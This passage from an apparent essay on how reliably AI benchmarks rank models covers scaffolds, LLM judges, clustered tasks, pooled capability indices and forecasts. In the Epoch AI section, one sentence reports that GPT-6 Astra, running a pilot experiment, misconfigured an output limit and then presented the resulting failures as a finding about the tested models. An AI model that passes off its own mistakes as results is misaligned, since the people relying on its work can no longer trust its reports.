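Relaxing the last assumption changes the advice less than one might expect. Suppose setting up a benchmark uses as much of the budget as running 20 tasks, and the total budget is still worth 450 tasks. Reliability then peaks at about 0.76 with 14 benchmarks of 12 tasks each. With more benchmarks, too little of the budget is left for running tasks, and reliability falls to 0.72 at 20 benchmarks.

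The variance estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the model-by-benchmark standard deviation runs from 0.12 to 0.80. Going from one benchmark to nine would raise reliability from 0.57 to 0.78 at the low end of that interval, and from 0.36 to 0.71 at the high end. We can therefore be fairly confident that using more benchmarks improves reliability, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Leading models are harder to rank, as in the earlier reliability calculation. If their general level varies half as much as that of the 54 models on HAL, reliability falls to 0.18 with one benchmark and 0.43 with nine pooled, so even the pooled ranking isn't trustworthy.

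### How much endless tasks would add

Hardy and colleagues also asked how reliably each HAL benchmark ranks models on its own kind of task. This analysis holds the benchmark fixed, so the benchmark terms drop out and the scaffold is the main remaining source of error. The table compares the current reliability with the limit it would approach as more similar tasks were added.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Current reliability | With endless tasks |
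|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The largest gain on any of the nine benchmarks is 0.097, for τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web has one of the longest task lists but the least reliable model ranking. It ranks complete agents with a reliability of 0.97, because differences between scaffolds then count as part of what it measures. A company buying a finished agent can therefore trust that leaderboard much more than a researcher who wants to know which model is best.

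Since extra tasks add so little, evaluators can cut many of them. Running all of HAL costs more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced design would be about as reliable for $19,000. Their largest projected saving, 83%, comes from running about 14 tasks per benchmark for $8,144, but this would lower reliability to about 0.71.

They checked this by drawing random sets of tasks from the real data. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the model ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. Models still moved by about four places on average. Every draw included all nine benchmarks, so the check shows that the shorter lists are precise enough but doesn't test whether the ranking would hold with different benchmarks.

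Adding questions is sometimes the right way to reduce error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used the same theory to estimate a model's accuracy on MMLU. The choice of questions caused about 80% of the error, so the method added new questions until none were left, and only then reworded the prompts. The advice differs because the aim was an accurate score on one exam, so a model's advantages specific to that exam do not count as error.

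### Scaffolds

In the nine-benchmark example, the scaffold causes 64% of the remaining error, so adding a second scaffold would help more than adding benchmarks. With the same 450 runs per model, 25 tasks on each of the nine benchmarks under two scaffolds would give a reliability of 0.83. Keeping one scaffold and doubling the number of benchmarks to 18 would give 0.78.

This estimate is based on little data. Each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark. The interval for the model-by-scaffold standard deviation is 0.05 to 0.61, which implies a reliability between 0.58 and 0.89 for the nine-benchmark design.

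Other studies also show that scaffolds can change scores a lot. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench. Scores typically spanned 15.6 percentage points when the same model appeared with several scaffolds, and 12.0 points when the same scaffold appeared with several models. Teams chose their own combinations, so part of the spread may come from differences in their effort. Repeat entries of the same model and scaffold also differed, typically by 5.4 points.

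Large changes in scores need not change the ranking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 customer-service tasks with different scaffolds. Switching from a tool-calling scaffold to ReAct lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 20 points each and GPT-4o by 27. The 20-point drop shared by all three doesn't affect their ranking. GPT-4o's extra seven points correspond to a single task, and they broke its tie with Claude Haiku 4.5. A one-task difference is well within the noise, since repeating one of the tests unchanged raised the score by 13 points.

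*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that model rankings should mostly survive a change of scaffold, because a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one is hard to build. An additive fit in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, with one effect per model and one per scaffold but no interactions, is weak evidence for this. It explained 98.9% of the variance in the SWE-bench scores, but it used 16 free parameters for 20 scores, so it would have fitted closely even if interactions were large.

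For benchmarks on HAL, Hardy and colleagues estimated how well the model rankings from two different scaffolds would agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, though the interval for the Online-Mind2Web estimate ran from near zero to 0.58.

When language models grade the answers, the choice of judge limits reliability in a similar way. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variance in 350,000 such grades and found that some judges consistently favour some models, an error that adding questions can't remove. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday instructions, one judge needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two judges with 30. On MT-Bench, the upper limit on a single judge's reliability was 0.60 when Anand drew the judges from a panel of nine, and 0.80 when he left out three that evaluators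 would be unlikely to choose today. Reliability thus depends on which judges the analyst considers plausible choices. The same is true of benchmarks, since a ranking that is reliable across coding benchmarks may be unreliable across a wider set.

### Removing benchmarks and checking against others

To see whether their results depended on any one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues removed each of the nine in turn and refitted the model. Most removals changed little, but without CORE-Bench Hard the projected reliability fell below 0.67. That benchmark has the widest range of scores, separates AI models best, and produces the ranking that agrees most closely with the pooled one.

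This weakens the assumption that benchmarks are interchangeable. Nine benchmarks like Online-Mind2Web would probably be worse than a few like CORE-Bench Hard, so it helps to select benchmarks before pooling them. However, CORE-Bench Hard makes up a large part of the pool, so its agreement with the pooled ranking doesn't prove that it could replace the other eight. Removing one model changed the variances much less than removing one benchmark did.

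The researchers then compared two pooled scores with four outside benchmarks. One was a plain average of a model's HAL scores, and the other was the model effect from their fit, which adjusts for the tasks and scaffolds each model happened to get. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. For two of the outside benchmarks, they first removed the HAL benchmark that overlapped with each.

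| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain average (95% interval) | Adjusted score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.75) | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.87) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 (−0.17 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.36 to 0.95) |
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 0.84) | 0.71 (0.15 to 0.93) |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) | 0.87 (0.38 to 0.98) |

On average, the adjusted score put about 89% of pairs in the right order, compared with 73% for the plain average. With so few models, though, none of the four differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the advantage probably comes from missing scores distorting the plain average, since only nine of the 54 models have scores on all nine benchmarks. Both methods pool the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show whether pooling beats a well-chosen short list.

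*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a similar study of safety tests, covered only four scaffolds and four benchmarks, too few to estimate reliability precisely. Its estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 59% of the variance, and the projected reliability for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks was only 0.51. Pooling scores raises reliability slowly when models that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another.

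### Tasks that share a source

The formula assumes that each new task adds independent evidence. Oh (2026), in *Position*, objects that tasks in the same benchmark often share a design and data sources, so adding more of them doesn't stabilise a ranking. Oh examined the top models on ten leaderboards and called a comparison fragile if it failed any of three tests. The leader had to win more than 60% of the tasks, its average lead had to exceed a fifth of the lead's standard deviation across tasks, and it had to stay ahead when a fifth of the tasks were removed. Between 39% and 75% of comparisons were fragile. On MMLU, the fragile share was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57.

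That last result is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because we would expect a steady fragility rate even if every subject were independent. The three tests use proportions that don't depend much on the number of tasks. If one model's average lead is 0.3 standard deviations with seven independent subjects, it remains about 0.3 with 57, so the result of the size test stays the same. But the standard error of the lead falls from 0.38 to 0.13 standard deviations, which makes the order of the two models much more certain.

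Better evidence comes from benchmarks whose tasks have a known origin. If each source supplies m tasks, and results on tasks from the same source correlate at ρ, the variance of the average score is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times what it would be with independent tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each school maths problem by changing names and numbers. There ρ was 0.74. By the formula, ten versions of each of ten problems are worth only about 13 independent problems. In practice, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 points with 100 different problem templates to 9.2 points with ten.

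Correlation between related questions sometimes adds only a little error. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project correlated at only about 0.04, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than at random raised the standard deviation by 25%. The effect is much larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, which has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Questions that share a rule correlate at about 0.90, so the test's thousands of questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the top three models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such clusters, and finds that they can be three times as large as the usual ones.

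The decomposition by Hardy and colleagues addresses part of the objection. Anything that all tasks in a benchmark share, such as a format that suits one model, belongs to the model-by-benchmark term, which adding tasks doesn't reduce. But the decomposition has no level for clusters of tasks within a benchmark, so it overstates how much information the tasks contain. This hardly affects the case for using several benchmarks. Even if clustering reduced the 450 tasks in the example to the equivalent of 45 independent ones, reliability would be 0.68 on nine benchmarks and 0.43 on one.

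The objection is more serious when whole benchmarks resemble one another. Suppose an evaluator wants to rank models on agent tasks in general but uses nine coding benchmarks, and models' advantages on them correlate at 0.5. The error from benchmarks then falls to five ninths of its value for a single benchmark, rather than to one ninth, and the true reliability is 0.57. The reliability calculated from a fit to those nine alone would be too high because it would not account for this correlation, as with the maths benchmarks in the six-test example.

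## Predicting results left out of the pool

If every benchmark in a pool favours the same kind of model, no calculation on the pool alone can detect that bias. A stricter test is whether the pooled score predicts results that were not used to build it. Hardy and colleagues ran this kind of test against outside agent benchmarks, but it covered at most 20 models per benchmark. The selection experiments also involved predicting hidden scores, but they tested lists of benchmarks rather than a single pooled score.

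### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people typically need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used it as an outside check on their capability scale. They took a random 60% or so of the models with both numbers, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used the line to predict the time horizons of the rest. They did the same with single benchmarks in place of the capability scale.

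| Predictor | R² on the held-out models |
|---|---|
| Pooled capability score | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |

Ho and colleagues could test only 18 of the benchmarks, because the other 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Six of the 18 predicted time horizons better than the pooled score did. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had a negative R², which means that guessing the average would have worked better.

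The six winners had at most 13 models each, about half as many as the pooled score. The pooled score therefore had roughly 26 models, about ten of them in the test set. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, ten models give a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.96 around its R² of 0.85, which easily includes the result for GPQA Diamond. FrontierMath had about ten models in total and about four in its test set, so the interval around its 0.97 runs from 0.20 to nearly 1. For a benchmark with five models, the split leaves three to fit the line and two to test it.

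Ho and colleagues warn that FrontierMath's result may be due to the small number of models. Choosing FrontierMath as the best predictor after seeing all 18 results would make the problem worse, because the best of 18 noisy figures is usually too high. A fairer comparison would test every predictor on the same models. The pooled score has one clear advantage: it exists for models that never took FrontierMath.

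The shared time trend inflates all of these figures, as it does the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose capability and time horizon both correlate with release date at 0.9. By the formula used earlier for two benchmarks, the date trend alone produces a correlation of 0.81, or an R² of 0.66, which is more than the typical single benchmark achieved. To reach an R² of 0.85, capability and time horizon must also correlate at about 0.59 once the trend is removed. The pooled score would then explain about a third of the variance in time horizon among models of the same age.

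The fitted line also shows how far such predictions can separate models:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A year of progress at the frontier raises the score by 0.55 units, which corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a factor of 2.1 in time horizon. If the logarithms of the time horizons have a standard deviation of 1.5, an R² of 0.85 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.8. The score therefore predicts a large difference between models released two years apart, but the differences it predicts among the leading models are hardly bigger than its errors.

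### Release date as a rival predictor

A direct way to deal with the trend is to compare release date with the pooled score as a predictor. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using 38 models and the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six ways to forecast a benchmark score from either a model's release date or its training computation. For each input, one method predicts the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other two first use a straight line to predict either PC1 or the model's Chatbot Arena rating, then apply the curve to that prediction.

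To imitate real forecasting, they sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method on the oldest group and tested it on the next, then added that group to the fitting data and tested on the one after, and so on. When PC1 was the predictor, they computed its weights without the target benchmark and only from models already released.

They first tested the curve alone, using each model's actual PC1, arena rating, training computation or release date. PC1 had the smallest typical error, at 6.8 percentage points, followed by arena rating (8.0), training computation (10.2) and release date (14.6). PC1 contains a good deal of information that release date does not, as expected in a sample where developers release small and large models at the same time.

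The next table shows the typical errors of the complete forecasts, in percentage points, for frontier models only. A model is at the frontier if no earlier model (or none trained with less computation) had scored higher.

| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through the arena rating | Through PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

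Forecasting from release date through PC1 did best. Part of its advantage over the direct forecast comes from having more data, since it fits its curve to all models rather than only frontier ones. The forecast through arena ratings also uses all models, so the fairer comparison is between PC1 and arena ratings, at 8.2 against 9.5. That gap is small given how few models are at the frontier and that some test periods lasted only two months. PC1 also had an advantage over arena ratings because its five inputs came from the same leaderboard as the target, while arena ratings come from users' votes.

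A line can fit the data well and still forecast poorly. Across the full data, every linear fit of PC1 or arena rating against date or computation had an R² above 0.91 for frontier models, yet the forecasts based on one of these fits were the worst of all (19.7 in the table).

### Forecasts for agents

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on agent benchmarks using the runner-up method instead of PC1, because many leading models lacked the scores needed to compute PC1, whereas almost all had an arena rating. They ran 17 models with one simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they used METR's results for eight models. A second set of forecasts added the best publicly reported results, which usually came from more elaborate scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved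 about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast with the best public results |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | – |

GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. The score was already 21 points above the simple-scaffold forecast and 12 points below the higher one, with five months left before the target date. A developer's headline result is closer to the higher forecast's conditions, so the score is compatible with that forecast but came too early to confirm it. That forecast also had a wide 95% interval for when the best agents would reach 90%, from October 2025 to September 2027.

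Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too conservative, because most of their models predated training that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Even a perfect forecast here would be evidence for arena ratings and steady progress, not for PC1. Their evidence for PC1 comes from the six leaderboard benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning and following instructions rather than agent tasks.

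### Zhu's test on economic benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested prediction on tasks closer to paid work. The data come from a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard taken on 6 July 2026. Zhu counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve are "economic": GDPval, which compares work products from various professions; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets command-line tasks; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which an agent serves customers. The other eight test skills such as answering science questions, handling long documents and following instructions.

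Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before downloading the data, by 59 minutes according to the file timestamps.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, met |
| Removing the date trend lowers its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points, missed |
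| Economic benchmarks then form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | Missed |
| Several factors predict economic benchmarks better than one index | Interval above zero, and better on most of the four | Met with linear methods |

We can conclude little from the near miss, because its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The drop was 24.1 points with one row per model instead of one per setting.

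The structural results seem to strongly support using a single number. PC1 explained 79.4% of the variance, all the correlations were positive, and parallel analysis kept one dimension. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor. A harder version of Terminal-Bench and a test of factual knowledge also loaded most heavily on that factor, so "economic" may not be the best name for what these benchmarks share.

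Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group's scores using factors and weights estimated from the other four groups. The table shows the results averaged over the four economic benchmarks, and each row uses the learning method that worked best for it. Errors are in standard deviations.

| Information used | Typical error | R² |
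|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 0.74 | 0.459 |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.771 |
| First rotated factor | 0.95 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.43 | 0.808 |
| Three factors and model details | 0.44 | 0.800 |

The plain average explains more than half of the variance that date and scale leave unexplained. This is better evidence for pooling than the time-horizon result, because it shows how much the pooled score adds beyond date. Three factors predict better than the plain average, with a mean squared error lower by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The difference was almost the same when each model counted only once. Three factors had lower error on all four benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

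The gain is modest, since typical errors shrink by about 9%. Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the gain isn't specific to economic ones. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and kept the other three as predictors, so the results don't show how well a pool with no economic benchmarks would predict them. Zhu also didn't test a short list of chosen benchmarks against the full pool.

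### Why the first factor predicted so little

The first factor's R² of 0.110 is weak evidence against single scores, because this factor is not PC1. Zhu rotated the three factors so that each lies close to one group of benchmarks, and allowed them to correlate. After this rotation, general capability shows up mainly as the correlation between the factors. Even with the date trend removed, two of the three pairs correlated at 0.67 and 0.72.

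Zhu doesn't explain the low figure, but it may result from the formula for the factor scores. The standard weights for correlated factors are R⁻¹ΛΦ, where R holds the correlations between benchmarks, Λ the loadings and Φ the correlations between factors. Zhu used R⁻¹Λ, without Φ, for the predictive test. Each factor's score then contains only the variation that the other factors don't explain, which removes most of the general capability.

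An example with two factors, F₁ and F₂, shows how much this matters. If they correlate at 0.7 and we could measure them without error, the score for the first would be proportional to

F₁ − 0.7 × F₂

F₁ shares 85% of its variance with the sum F₁ + F₂, a simple measure of the general level, while the score above shares only 15%. A predictor built this way could easily have an R² near 0.11, no matter how important general capability is.

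PC1 keeps the shared part that this score removes. These benchmarks have a mean rank correlation of 0.79, so PC1 is close to a plain average and would probably have predicted about as well as one, with an R² near 0.77. But Zhu published only a comparison between three factors and the plain average, so citing it as evidence that three factors predict better than PC1 is extrapolation.

The same scoring choice may help explain why the result reverses with other learning methods. Three factors did better with ridge regression and elastic net, two forms of linear regression that penalise large weights. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, three factors did worse than the plain average on all four benchmarks. For random forests, the typical error rose from 0.49 to roughly 0.69.

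A linear regression can add the three scores back together and recover the general capability. A decision tree splits on one score at a time, and each score alone contains little of that capability. The tree would need many splits to reconstruct the sum, and 96 configurations are too few to support them. The plan didn't specify a learning method, and Zhu judged the hypothesis by the methods that fitted best, which is partly why it passed. That choice is reasonable because those methods also had the lowest errors when given only the plain average.

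### Why one dimension can pass one test and fail another

Parallel analysis found one dimension in Zhu's data, yet extra dimensions improved the predictions. Parallel analysis sets a much higher threshold than the prediction test. With twelve standardised benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. PC1's was 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components. To pass parallel analysis, the second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, or 64% of the remaining variance. It had 0.91, or 37%. That is about six times the average of the ten components after it, so the second component was probably more than noise, but it fell well short of the threshold.

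Zhu attributes part of the disagreement to the small sample, which raises the random eigenvalues. But a larger sample would lower the threshold only towards 1, and 0.91 would still fail. The results differ mainly because the tests use different criteria. Parallel analysis retains a second dimension only if it is large compared with those found in uncorrelated random data. For prediction, a second dimension only has to reduce the error for a particular target, and an extra four percentage points of explained variance are enough for that.

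Suppose a coding benchmark depends mostly on general capability and slightly on a skill that matters for only two other tests. That skill contributes little to the twelve benchmarks' total variance, so parallel analysis discards it. A regression can still use the two related tests to improve its prediction of the coding benchmark. Terminal-Bench v2.1 is an example, since its predictors included a harder version of the same test.

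The results with more factors support this explanation. The advantage over the plain average was 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three and 0.058 with four, then levelled off at 0.059 with five. A finding of "one dimension" is therefore a reason to expect a single score to rank models well across the pool, but not to discard the separate scores when predicting a particular kind of work.

### Epoch AI's own work

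Predicting a benchmark from other benchmarks does not show how well the capability score predicts useful work. Epoch AI tested this on tasks from its own office. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the output against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A grade of 100% means Epoch AI could hand over the task, and anything less means someone would have to reject or revise the result.

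Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model scoring 65% on a task may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean that the task is 65% automated. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the tested models rather than a mistake in its own set-up.

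GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that round, each averaging 65%. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra was then tied with Claude Opus 5.5 for first place on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5.1 was behind them with 166. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record at the time, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering index, despite its higher overall score.

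The index and the graders' scores diverged more clearly a month later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But when Hong (2026) compared six models on Epoch AI's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard for employees. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, OpenAI's best model had not improved on Epoch AI's tasks since October, although it had gained several points on the index.

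Some of the gap may be due to chance. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is 10.6 points and the gap is not statistically significant.

Other tests of professional work put the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). That comparison covered all 122 tasks for Astra but only 113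 for Fable, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

We would expect large gaps in both directions if the models are similar overall but good at different things. Scores of 65% and 82% differ by 0.90 in log-odds. Hardy and colleagues estimated a model-by-benchmark variance of 0.27 for agent benchmarks. With that variance, two models with the same general capability would typically differ by √(2 × 0.27), or 0.73, on a new benchmark. They would differ by 0.90 or more about one time in five, even without noise from tasks or scaffolds. The estimate comes from other models and from pass-or-fail tasks, so this calculation is only a guide, but it suggests that a 17-point gap is compatible with equal general capability.

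A tie on the index therefore doesn't mean two models are interchangeable for a particular job. By the same rough calculation, a model half a standard deviation ahead in general capability has about a 70% chance of leading on a new benchmark, and one about 1.2 standard deviations ahead has a 90% chance. More benchmarks of the same kind would make the index a more precise measure of the general lead, but a buyer still couldn't tell from it which model suits their own work.

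The buyer can still save most of the effort by using the index to rule out models that are far behind, then trying the few that remain on a sample of real tasks and grading the results by hand. Epoch AI made one such decision itself. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.
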